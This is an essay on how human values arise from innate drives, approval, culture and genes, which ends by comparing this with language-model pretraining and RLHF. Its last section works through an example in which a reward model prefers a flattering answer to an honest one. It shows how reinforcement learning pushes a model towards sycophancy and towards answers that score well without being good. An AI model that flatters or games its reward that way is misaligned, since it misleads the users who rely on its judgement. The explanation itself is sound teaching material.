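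By the age of about three, children also object when others do things differently. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, cites experiments in which three-year-olds protest when a puppet fails to do what an adult has done, telling it, "No, it does not go like this!" They have turned something they saw once into a rule for everybody. Copying alone does not easily explain their objections, because the adult never corrected a puppet.

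### Being told, and being liked

Teaching works faster than copying and can pass on things that a child will never see. But the child has to believe the teacher, and the lesson has to connect with something the child already cares about. An experiment by James Sorce and colleagues (1985) shows that a mother's expression can be enough to teach a baby. They put one-year-olds on a sheet of glass with what looked like a small drop beneath it. The babies hesitated at the edge and looked at their mothers. Of the 19 babies whose mothers looked happy, 14 crossed, compared with none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid.

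The babies may have learned from the frightened face that the drop was dangerous, in which case they also needed to dislike danger. Or they may have found the face itself unpleasant and been avoiding that. These explanations are usually hard to tell apart in teaching, but the difference is crucial for approval, because a smile that only conveys information won't influence a child who doesn't care about what she learns from it.

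*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms begin to spread this way. In the temporal-difference rule, a smile is the reward, r. If a boy tidies his room and his father smiles at him, tidying gains value as the jingle did.

People can use approving smiles to teach a child to value almost anything, provided the child already finds smiles rewarding. This is harder to do with sugar or pain. Approval is therefore a good candidate explanation for why humans have so many different moralities.

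A baby could learn to value smiles because they tend to arrive with milk and warmth. If so, smiles should lose value for anyone who finds that the smiles they receive no longer lead to other rewards. Yet adults can feel good for days after a compliment from a stranger they will never meet again. Either approval has led to other rewards often enough in their lives to keep its value, or part of its value is innate.

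### Byrnes's social rewards

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steve Byrnes proposes that a single innate circuit rewards people both for the happiness of others and for being liked. Nobody has found the circuit, and Byrnes calls this part of his work speculative and "oversimplified at best".

The idea that Xiu thinks you are cute is learned, so Byrnes faces the same problem that Turner raised about the fear of death, and his solution resembles his account of spiders. He supposes that the steering subsystem, where he locates the innate drives, has crude detectors for faces, voices and eye contact. Another part of the brain has spent years learning to predict your feelings from your thoughts. When you notice your friend Zoe, a detector fires and your attention shifts away from your body for a fraction of a second. The predictor then has only your thoughts about Zoe as input,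 so it registers how Zoe seems to feel. Because a detector has just fired, the steering subsystem can treat the result as Zoe's feeling rather than yours.

What happens next depends on whether you regard her as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake when you deal with her. Put very roughly, the circuit multiplies these together:

reward = stakes × friend (+1) or enemy (−1) × how the other person seems to feel

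With some invented numbers, this gives:

| Who | Stakes | Friend or enemy | Seems to feel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, pleased | 1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Boss, pleased | 3 | +1 | +2 | +6 |
| Friend, hurt | 2 | +1 | −2 | −4 |
| Rival, hurt | 2 | −1 | −2 | +4 |

So the same circuit would produce compassion for friends and pleasure at the misfortunes of enemies.

According to Byrnes, the same mechanism also produces the desire to be liked, without any extra parts. The detectors respond most strongly when somebody turns to face you, meets your eye or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. So the feelings that reward you most often are other people's feelings about you, and you learn to want people to be pleased with you, as well as to be happy in general.

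A child could learn a norm this way. When the girl peeks at a card and her aunt looks up and frowns, the girl gets a negative reward, and her brain associates it with what she was thinking about, which was peeking. Byrnes also argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that people can get these rewards just by thinking. Someone who is alone and realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased straight away. So the girl may feel bad about peeking even when her aunt is out, because she can picture the frown. This is one way fair play could begin as an instrumental goal and become something she values for itself.

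A reward for other people's happiness would not by itself make anyone good. A person who finds a friend's suffering unpleasant can help the friend, but can also look away or decide that the friend deserved it. Byrnes thinks approval is part of the reason people don't always look away, since it is pleasant to think of oneself as kind. He also thinks approval restrains sympathy. Sympathy alone would give us a motive to slip a happiness drug into a miserable friend's drink, but most of us wouldn't, in large part because we imagine how the friend would react.

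In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives several reasons to think that the desire to be liked is innate. Children crave admiration very early, even when it gets them nothing. Adults do too. Byrnes would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. He believes that the desire exists in every culture. It also varies a lot between people and seems almost absent in some psychopaths, whereas everybody acquires a learned behaviour like scratching an itch with their fingernails. Groups of cells in the hypothalamus control some social behaviour in rodents, which makes a similar arrangement in humans more plausible.

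The point about variation is weak because people can differ without differing innately, as with the two sisters and the olives. Twin studies are better evidence. The fact that the desire is universal doesn't prove much either, since babies everywhere depend on people who are nicer to them when pleased. The Tom Hanks example is better because it separates being admired from benefiting from it, although a habit learned from useful admirers might carry over to others.

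Research on pride offers some support. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues asked people in ten small-scale societies how proud various acts and qualities would make them, and how highly they would regard someone else for them. The two sets of answers matched closely. Sznycer told Estrada, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, that pride is "an internal reward" that draws us towards acts that make others value us. To do this, pride has to come before the approval, just as the girl pictures her aunt's frown beforehand.

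There is less evidence for an innate reward for other people's welfare. Rats will free a trapped companion if they are friendly towards it, but Byrnes admits that this doesn't require his circuit, since a rat might just like the sound of a happy squeak. The evidence from toddlers is more persuasive. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) found that most 18-month-olds would pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped and couldn't reach, without praise or reward. In a later study, toddlers who had been given toys for helping went on to help less than those who had received nothing. This would be surprising if they had been helping to get rewards, but toddlers that age have already had a lot of practice at pleasing adults, so they may have learned to help.

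Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that empathy needs no special reward. He thinks that because imagining someone punching another man is similar to imagining someone punching you, some of the bad feeling carries over. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains can tell similar things apart, just as people can like feta and dislike tofu. If watching the other man get punched never hurts you, your brain should learn that it doesn't matter. I find this hard to fault as a claim about the learning rule, but the argument also depends on how quickly real brains correct such mistakes, which neither of them has measured.

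Punishment is also hard to explain. The girl plays fair because she wants her aunt to approve of her, but that doesn't directly explain why she is furious with her cousin for cheating. Perhaps her anger shows her aunt that she is against cheating. That works only if people already take anger as a sign of disapproval, so somebody must first have gotten angry for another reason. Byrnes suggests that ordinary clashes came first. People get angry with anyone who spoils things for them, others notice that anger goes with disapproval, and anger then becomes a way to display one's values. This explanation is plausible but untested.

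### Heyes and the learned machinery of norms

Many researchers think that evolution gave people something more specialised than a desire for approval. In Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich's 2006 framework, one innate mechanism learns the local group's rules, which vary from place to place, and another stores them and makes people want to follow them and punish those who don't. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes this system as a package for acquiring, complying with and enforcing rules.

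Its supporters point out that every known society has norms, and that children adopt them early. Adults also follow norms even when they gain nothing by it. They tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and in anonymous experiments they spend their own money to punish players who contribute nothing.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks that people learn much of their mental equipment from other people, and she calls such equipment "cognitive gadgets". Reading is the clearest example. Part of a literate person's brain specialises in recognising written words, but writing is too recent for evolution to have built a reading module. Children acquire this specialisation by being taught to read. Heyes argues that explicit thinking about rules, such as judging what is allowed or criticising a rule-breaker, develops in the same way, through conversation and correction. If she is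 right, a generation of adults who stopped correcting their children would fail to pass on their rules, and might also fail to pass on the ability to think explicitly about rules.

The evidence for innate equipment is weaker if children could learn to handle norms from experience. A behavior can be universal without being innate: all societies cook, but nobody thinks there is a gene for it. A three-year-old who scolds a puppet may have learned to do so from three years of adults telling her how things are done. An adult who tips in a strange town shows that he values tipping for its own sake, but not how he came to value it. Heyes doesn't claim to have shown that her account is right. She wants both sides to test whether children can handle norms before they have had enough experience to learn how, and whether children with more of the relevant experience get better at it.

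Heyes has made a similar argument about imitation. To copy a raised eyebrow, a baby has to match something she sees with a movement she can only feel. Heyes thinks babies learn to make this match largely because adults copy them. When the baby raises her eyebrows, her father does the same, and she comes to connect the sight with the feeling. This view fits the doubts about whether newborns imitate at all. It also bears on the exception to the argument about drives, because if children have to learn to copy, copying can't be what gets their learning started.

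Heyes's account relies on general learning processes that humans share with many animals, including learning from reward, which requires something to count as a reward. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she adds that humans are born unusually tolerant of one another, inclined to attend to faces and voices, and ready to find other people's company and responses rewarding. This last trait is similar to Byrnes's desire to be liked. Heyes and Byrnes both reject an innate module for norms, and both use reward and learning to explain most of what such a module would explain.

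### Prinz's case against innate morality

The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further than Heyes. In *Is Morality Innate?* (2008), he argues that morality is not innate. In his view, to think that stealing is wrong is to be disposed to feel guilty if you steal and angry if someone else does. He thinks upbringing can explain how stealing comes to set off those emotions.

When a child steals, parents discipline the child mainly by punishing them, withdrawing affection, or pointing out how upset the victim is. These methods respectively produce fear, sadness, and distress at someone else's distress, which are all emotions the child can already feel. After enough repetitions, the thought of stealing brings on the emotion without the parent doing anything. Prinz suggests that guilt is largely sadness that has acquired new causes.

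Prinz also denies that there are universal moral rules for an innate morality to explain. Like Locke, he points out that societies have differed widely, for example over whom it is acceptable to kill. Most societies forbid killing one's neighbours without a reason, but a society that allowed it wouldn't last long, so people could arrive at this rule everywhere without being born with it. Nativists reply that small children already distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting, from conventions, such as not talking in class. Prinz answers that children could learn the distinction from adults, who react differently to the two. For example, a parent whose son hits someone talks about the other child's pain, while a teacher whose pupil chatters talks about the rules.

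This is a strong case against innate moral rules, but it isn't evidence against innate drives, since each kind of discipline depends on one. A smack would have taught nothing to the children from Pakistan who couldn't feel pain. Withdrawing affection works only on a child who wants it, and pointing to another child's tears works only if they bother the child being disciplined. Prinz openly accepts this, since he claims that morality is built from emotions that aren't themselves moral.

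Prinz and Byrnes disagree about what sympathy is. Newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear an equally loud artificial noise. They seem to catch distress from each other, and this may be all that Prinz needs. But a child who only caught distress would be just as happy to leave the room as to help, since either would end her own distress. The circuit Byrnes proposes would make her want the other child to feel better, though he concedes that it would also tempt her to look away. In practice, a mother who points to the tears of a child her daughter has hurt seldom relies on sympathy alone. She also keeps her daughter in the room until she apologizes, and smiles when she does.

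## How far culture and genes each shape adult values

Parents can teach a child to apologise when she would rather not. Over time, the people around her can also teach her to enjoy food that burns her mouth, to fast all day, or to give up sex for life. The innate drives that culture seems to have overcome in these cases may still be present, but outweighed by something stronger or directed at a new object.

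### Chilli, fasting and celibacy

The chemical that makes chillies hot acts on the same nerve endings as scalding water. Babies and most other mammals dislike it, yet a large part of the world's population eats chilli every day for pleasure. The psychologist Paul Rozin went to a village in southern Mexico to find out how people come to like it. He and Deborah Schiller reported in 1980 that adults there gave small children a little chilli at a time, without forcing it on them, and that the children watched everyone older enjoy it. By about age five to eight, most were adding it to their own food.

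Regular eaters were only slightly less sensitive to chilli than other people, and many said they liked the burn itself, so numbness alone doesn't explain why they ate it. Exposure wasn't enough either, since the village's dogs and pigs ate spicy leftovers every day but still chose plain food when they could.

Rozin suggested that people enjoy the burn of chilli because they know it is harmless, as they enjoy roller coasters and sad films. Children may also like being seen to eat what adults eat. Either way, an older pleasure has become attached to a sensation that people are born disliking, which is what Hutcheson thought custom could do. The drive to avoid pain is still there, since people who enjoy eating chillies still dislike getting chilli in their eyes. So "redirected" seems the best description, although nobody has shown exactly which older pleasure is involved.

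Muslims who fast during Ramadan eat and drink nothing between dawn and sunset for a month. They still get hungry, and the fast would be no sacrifice if they didn't. Their devotion outweighs their hunger until sunset.

Celibacy is harder to classify. Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former monk, estimated in 1990 that only about half of American Catholic priests were celibate at any one time. Many of his cases came from therapy, so his estimate may be too low. Still, the Church treats celibacy as something a priest must keep working at, which suggests that sexual desire usually remains and something else outweighs it. Some monks and nuns say that their love of God has absorbed this desire, but that is difficult to test. The Skoptsy, a Russian sect that began in the eighteenth century, castrated themselves to be rid of lust, evidently because they didn't trust teaching to remove it.

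Teaching has not clearly removed a drive in any of these cases. But they are extreme examples, chosen because culture overrode a drive, so they can't explain why one ordinary adult is more religious or more generous than another.

### Comparing twins

To find out how far culture and genes each shape adult values, researchers compare identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins have virtually the same genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some value than fraternal twins are, their extra shared genes are a likely reason.

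The usual model divides the differences between people into three parts, called A, C and E. A is the part associated with genetic differences, or the *heritability*. C, the shared environment, is whatever else makes twins alike, such as having the same parents and school. E is everything that makes identical twins differ, such as an illness or a friend that only one had. As *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* points out, E also includes measurement error, so a bad questionnaire makes individual experience look more important than it is.

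Researchers then measure how closely twins' scores match. A correlation of 1 means that one twin's score tells you the other's exactly, and 0 means that it tells you nothing. Identical twins share all of A and all of C, while fraternal twins share half of A and all of C:

identical correlation = A + C

fraternal correlation = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½A. Doubling that gives the formula named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

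A = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

Suppose the correlation is 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. The share of the differences associated with genes (A) is then 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 40%. The share associated with the shared environment (C) is 0.50 − 0.40 = 10%, and the share associated with everything else (E) is 1 − 0.50 = 50%.

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* gives correlations for 423 identical and 408 fraternal twin pairs. The correlations for one trait, self-transcendence (roughly, feeling part of something larger than oneself), are almost the same as those in the invented example.

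| Trait | Identical | Fraternal | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Cooperativeness | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Persistence | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.90 | −0.34 | 0.44 |

The home's share in the last row is negative, which is impossible. The formula assumes that the effects of genes add up, so fraternal twins should be at least half as alike as identical twins. It fails when a trait depends on a particular combination of genes, because identical twins share the whole combination but fraternal twins rarely do. Researchers therefore usually fit a model that doesn't allow negative shares. For persistence, the Swedish study's model gave a heritability of 0.52 and no effect of shared environment.

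The method also assumes that people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. And it assumes that parents don't choose partners who resemble them, which is plainly false for politics.

### Politics and morals

Political values are the best studied. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, examined 1,440 German families with twins who were about 15, 21 or 27 years old. Authoritarianism here means a preference for obedience, convention and collective security. According to their review, earlier studies attributed 30% to 50% of the variation in authoritarianism to genetic differences and 10% to 30% to the shared environment.

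In one of those earlier studies, which combined self-reports with reports from people who knew the participants, identical twins correlated at 0.88 and fraternal twins at 0.60. Falconer's formula gives a heritability of 0.56 and a shared environment of 0.32. But the twins' parents also resembled each other, with a correlation of 0.45. When people marry partners similar to themselves, their fraternal twins share more of the relevant genes than the formula assumes. The formula counts the resulting extra similarity as an effect of the home, so it overestimates shared environment and underestimates heritability.

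Kandler and colleagues dealt with this by including parents and other siblings in the new study. They found that parents passed on authoritarian attitudes partly through genes and partly in other ways. The two routes also overlapped, since parents who value obedience can both pass on genes that incline a child towards it and reward it at home. They found no reliable sign of this overlap, or of non-genetic transmission from parents, for a second attitude, the belief that some groups should rank above others.

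The researchers had expected genes to matter more with age, as young people leave home and choose their own company, but found no significant change. The influence of surroundings that only the twins shared did grow, perhaps because adult twins keep the same friends. It was unimportant for authoritarianism at 15 but significant among the adults. However, the study compared different people at each age and measured each attitude with only four questions.

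Estimates of how far genes and culture each shape moral values depend heavily on how researchers measure those values. In moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, people everywhere build their morality on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to *Moral Foundations Predict Religious Orientations in New Zealand*, the theory is that genes provide a "first draft" of the moral mind, which culture then revises. If the first draft differs from person to person, these concerns should be heritable.

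Kevin Smith and colleagues (2016) tested this on Australian twins and found little sign of it. According to a reply on the website for Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, their first questionnaire was so short and poor that it measured almost nothing. This complaint is reasonable, since measurement error is counted in E. But a later reanalysis designed to make the heritability look as large as possible still found no more than 0.24. Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, then ran two studies with 2,020 people in total. They used a statistical model that identifies what several questions have in common, and reported strong heritability.

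*Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* and other studies that ask about moral dilemmas have also found genetic influence. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes one by Timothy Bates, again with Australian twins. Caring equally about everyone's welfare was 58% heritable, and willingness to harm some people for the greater good was 42% heritable. Growing up in the same home made little difference. The genetic influences on the two traits were largely separate, so people can inherit a tendency towards one without the other.

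The home does seem to influence a few values. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* examined how much people care about leaving something good to later generations, and found that the shared environment mattered at least as much as genes in 756 pairs of American twins. By contrast, *The winding roads to adulthood* found that concern for the environment was 53% heritable among young adults, compared with an average of 34% across all the traits it measured.

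Heritability of about a third to a half would fit most of these results, with the home usually contributing less. But that range relies on the twin method, which some geneticists distrust.

### The gap between twins and measured genes

Researchers can now check twin estimates against DNA. They read hundreds of thousands of genetic variants in large numbers of unrelated people and calculate how much of the variation in a trait is associated with them. The results are almost always lower than the twin estimates. In *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev compares the two methods. For height, the measured variants explain 45% of the differences between people, compared with 70% to 80% in twin studies. For behavioural problems, the figures are 6% and 58%.

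Even the lower numbers may be too high, because genes can be correlated with social advantages they don't cause. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* quotes the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, who looked at heritability estimates meant to count only the direct effects of people's own genes. The median for 17 behavioural traits was 0.048, although the estimate for cognitive ability was 0.23.

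Some of the gap probably comes from rare variants that these studies don't measure. Gusev thinks much of it arises because twin studies count some effects of the home as genetic. In his example, a peanut allergy develops only in children who have a certain gene variant and aren't exposed to peanuts early. Identical twins share both the gene and the home, so they always match. If the variant is rare, a fraternal twin of an allergic child has about an even chance of having it, so fraternal twins correlate at about 0.5. Falconer's formula then gives a heritability of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, which attributes none of the variation to the home. Yet if half of all homes keep peanuts away from babies, half of the children with the variant never become allergic, and the gene by itself explains only about half of the variation.

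Values could work the same way. A taste for ritual might make someone devout if she grows up in a religious home but not if she grows up in a secular one. A twin study would attribute the whole effect to genes.

Alexander doubts that such interactions explain most of the gap. If they did, adoption studies should give much lower figures than twin studies, because adopted children don't share homes with their biological parents, but he says the figures are similar. Genes should also predict differences between siblings especially well, since siblings share a home, but they predict them worse. These are good objections to Gusev's explanation, but they don't show that the twin figures are right. Gusev points to three large twin samples in which the heritability of intelligence came out at 0.36, 0.98 and 0.24, a spread that casts doubt on the method's reliability.

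Both sides accept that genes affect behaviour, and Gusev says they directly affect essentially every trait. The size of those effects is still disputed, so it would be unwise to rely much on the difference between a heritability of 0.2 and one of 0.5.

### Miller's case against shard theory

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used twin studies to argue against shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of how values grow out of simple innate rewards. He thought it came too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He cited a review of 2,748 twin studies, covering 17,804 traits of every kind, across which heritability averaged 0.49. He also argued that if genes supplied only a few crude rewards at birth and experience did the rest, genes should matter less as people grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

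Miller also rejected Turner's argument that genes can't make us afraid of death because they can't locate the idea of death in the brain. Genes can build a spine without having to locate one, and Miller saw no reason why a fear should be different. Turner's side agreed that evolution could favour people who avoid dying, but replied that the idea of death, unlike a spine, has to be learned.

The replies about heritability are more persuasive. Turner pointed out that mathematical skill is also heritable, even though our ancestors didn't need algebra and the genome presumably doesn't encode it. Genes might affect how fast certain parts of the brain learn, and some of those parts later turn out to be useful for mathematics. Someone else gave the example of playing basketball, which is probably heritable largely because height is.

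Innate rewards also keep working after birth. Pope compared people to a program that learns from a reward function. At first the program acts at random, and its reward function has no visible effect. The longer it trains, the more its behaviour depends on what the function rewards. Suppose one girl finds praise twice as rewarding as another does. At age two they may behave much alike, but by thirty the first may have chosen a career on the stage. Although no gene is specific to theatre, her genes would have affected her values more and more as she grew up.

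Steve Byrnes gave an example closer to Miller's own evidence. A child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't become an authoritarian before she hears them. By adulthood, she has met more people and heard more arguments, and some of them have appealed to her. Byrnes admitted that he didn't know what kind of reward could have this effect, which is a serious gap in the explanation.

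His example also implies that political attitudes should become more heritable with age, but the evidence on that is mixed. Kandler and colleagues cite an earlier study that found almost no genetic influence on conservatism in adolescence and substantial influence after age 21. But the families they studied themselves showed no clear increase between ages 15 and 27.

Miller's evidence rules out the view that upbringing alone makes adults differ. Pope never held that view, and said he would have guessed that genes explain about half of the differences. But he also said that shard theory makes no strong prediction about heritability beyond ruling out the extremes. Because the theory fits nearly any figure, a particular heritability estimate within that range doesn't support it. Twin studies could show that genes affect a value without showing whether they do so through an inborn detector, a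 stronger reward or a physical trait such as long legs.

### What everyone shares

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait between people is associated with differences in their genes. Genes cause almost everyone to be born with two feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero. The genes for growing feet hardly differ between people, and most people with fewer than two feet lost one through accident or disease.

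The same is true of drives. If every human being is born liking sugar and hating pain, a twin study can't detect that, only that some people like sugar more than others. The children from Pakistan who couldn't feel pain showed how much the ability to feel it depends on one gene, but the mutation is so rare that it adds almost nothing to the heritability of pain in the general population.

Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, defends heritability against critics such as Turkheimer, who objects that every trait needs both genes and an environment. According to Morris, when people ask how genetic something is, they are always asking how far genes account for differences within some group. Measuring those differences helps explain why one sister is more devout than the other, but not why both care what their mother thinks.

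Twin studies also miss any effect that culture has on everyone in the sample. Nearly all the twins in a German study have grown up believing that slavery is wrong. Many Europeans disagreed a few centuries ago, and genes can't have changed enough since then to explain the shift. But twin studies only account for differences among the twins, so culture's effect on a belief they all share doesn't show up in the results.

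Heritability can rise even when the effect of genes stays the same. Suppose genes contribute 40 units to the variation in some value and surroundings contribute 60, so its heritability is 40/100, or 0.40. If a country then gives all its children much the same schooling, and the variation from surroundings falls to 30, heritability rises to 40/70, or 0.57. Yet the schools may be shaping everyone's values more than before.

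### Schwartz's circle

Researchers have to compare societies to find what people share. Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, published surveys from 20 countries in 1992, and the work later spread to more than 80. People rated how important things such as wealth, obedience or a varied life were to them as guiding principles. Schwartz sorted the answers into ten broad values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security.

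Schwartz found that the ten values form a circle. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, and to care less about the values opposite it. Someone who cares a lot about power, for example, usually cares less about universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Much the same circle appeared in most of the countries. Societies also agreed more than one might expect about which values matter most. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that benevolence, care for the people close to you, usually ranked at or near the top, and power near the bottom.

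There is some evidence that genes help shape the circular pattern of values in Schwartz's model. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, gave people a score based on many genetic variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low. The score's association with their values rose and fell smoothly around the circle, as the model would predict. Genes that make people anxious might, for instance, make safety more rewarding to them and novelty less so.

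But a common structure need not be innate. Schwartz traced the ten values to problems that every society faces, such as meeting bodily needs, getting people to cooperate and keeping the group alive. Some of the values also conflict because of what they require. Nobody can always obey custom and always do something new, so people anywhere who tried to do both would learn from experience that they conflict.

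The method also has limits. Many of the early samples consisted of schoolteachers and students, who may be more alike across countries than the general populations are. The circle was less clear in some places where people had less schooling, and Schwartz's team wrote a simpler questionnaire partly for that reason. People could also rate only the values on his list. The list of moral foundations has already changed. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* explains that the theory's researchers have split fairness into equality and proportionality (getting what you deserve), making six foundations instead of five. What people call important may also differ from what they do. Most people, presumably including many who seek power, say they care more about kindness than power.

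Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found that, for most values, people within a country differ more from one another than countries differ on average. Conformity was the main exception. Culture can still shape how people interpret a value as general as benevolence. Two societies can value it equally but disagree about whether it requires a man to find his nephew a government job.

### The New Soviet Man

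Surveys only observe the values people already have, whereas the Soviet Union tried to change them. Its early leaders expected socialism to produce a new kind of person, who would work for the common good without needing a private reward. Leon Trotsky wrote in 1924 that the average human being would rise to the level of an Aristotle, a Goethe or a Marx. The country collapsed in 1991, after decades of black markets, bribery and theft from the workplace. People who believe human nature is hard to change often cite this as proof that culture can't override self-interest.

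Some evidence supports their view. In 1990, Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov telephoned people in Moscow and New York and asked them about prices, incomes and incentives. The answers from the two cities were similar in many ways, even though nearly all the Muscovites had gone to Soviet schools.

But historians dispute how far the project failed. Jochen Hellbeck, in *Revolution on My Mind* (2006), studied diaries from the 1930s whose writers tried hard, in private, to turn themselves into better communists. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared Germans from the former East and West and found that, years after reunification, those from the East were still more likely to want the state to provide for people. The difference seemed likely to last another generation or two.

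The communist attempt to teach selflessness was never a fair test of human nature. The government that preached selflessness also ran labour camps and gave its officials their own shops. Someone who bribed the butcher during a meat shortage may have cared about the common good and also had children to feed. The schools could have failed because they taught badly, or because pupils could see that their teachers didn't believe the lessons. The German results show that life under communism can change what people think a government owes them, but not whether it could ever have made parents care as much about strangers' children as about their own.

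## What AI training supplies in place of innate drives

Soviet teachers worked with children who had felt hunger, fear and affection for years before their first lesson. Language model developers start with a network to which nothing matters. They first train it on human culture in written form, and by the time they reward it for an answer, it has processed more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

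### Learning to predict

A language model is a neural network whose *weights*, often billions of numbers, determine which output follows from a given input. The weights start out random, so the output is random too, and nobody scores it yet. Engineers have chosen the network's layout and learning rule, much as genes set the cortex's layout and learning rules in Byrnes's theory, but they haven't added anything like his steering subsystem.

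During pretraining, the network receives a stretch of human writing and gives a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually follows:

loss = −log₂ p(next token | text so far)

This is the same measure of surprise that Kidd and colleagues applied to babies watching boxes, though programmers normally use natural logarithms, which only changes the units. Suppose the text is "she was furious because her cousin had", and the next word is "cheated". An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives "cheated" a probability of about 1 in 50,000, for a loss of 15.6 bits. If training raises the probability to 1/8, the loss falls to 3 bits, and at 1/2 it is 1 bit. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss,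 then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Engineers choose the loss formula and the training text, but the correct prediction is always whatever the writer put next, whether or not it was true or kind. If a story's hero cheats at cards and gets away with it, the network scores just as well for predicting that. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the result a "shape shifter" that can imitate any part of its training text. The loss no longer applies once pretraining ends, but its effects stay in the weights.

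Pretraining comes close to producing a learner that passively copies what it is given. The network needs an unlearned rule for changing itself, which is all that the weaker version of premise 1 requires, but it doesn't need to prefer one state of the world to another. The prediction loss ranks some guesses above others, so it is a starting drive in a thin sense, but it applies only to the guesses and not to what happens to anybody. Training on this loss also doesn't show that the finished model aims to predict well, just as people trained by pleasure need not aim at pleasure.

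### Chosen answers and scored answers

A model that has only been pretrained doesn't work well as an assistant. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because people often write questions in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents much the same steps as typical.

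OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained the model on those answers with the same prediction loss. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the loss at this stage covers only the tokens of the answer, not the prompt. The model is still learning to copy, but it is now scored on text written by people whom OpenAI selected and instructed.

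Contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, r. The scores are meant to predict people's choices by this rule:

chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that a contractor is equally likely to prefer either one. If answer 1 leads by 1 point, the predicted chance that the contractor prefers it is 73%, and if it leads by 2, the chance is 88%. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model could not have matched all of them.

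Reinforcement learning came last. The model wrote answers to customers' prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training program made high-scoring answers more likely. It tried to maximise the average of:

r(x, y) − β log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. p_new is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and p_old is the probability before reinforcement learning began. The second part is a penalty for differing from the earlier model, and β sets its size. If an answer is as likely as before, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. OpenAI included the penalty because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement. A model optimised too strongly for the reward model's score can find answers that score well but aren't good.

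Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a bad poem. The reward model gives 2 points to an honest answer and 3 to a flattering one. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the honest answer a quarter of the time and the flattering one 1 time in 64. Without a penalty, the model would do best by always flattering. With the penalty, the best compromise makes each answer's probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by 2^(r/β), if we use logarithms to base 2. With β at 0.5, this gives:

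| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × 2^(r/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/4 | 2 | 4 |
| Flattering | 1/64 | 3 | 1 |

The honest answer was 16 times as likely as the flattering one and is now 4 times as likely. The reward has shifted the balance towards flattery, but the honest answer is still more likely because of the earlier training. An answer that started with a probability of zero would stay at zero, whatever its reward. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some of the original prediction training into this stage, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

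The method worked very well by the contractors' standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect the preferences of one group, mainly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also influenced the results through its instructions, which prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request might be harmful, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

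Developers have since added other rewards. According to Karpathy, they increasingly train models on tasks scored for success, and they select versions by testing which ones people use most. He writes that a model therefore has an "innate urge" to guess what the task is and "deeply craves an upvote". These pressures make flattery more likely, but "craves" is a figure of speech, and "innate" is an odd word for something added at the end of training.

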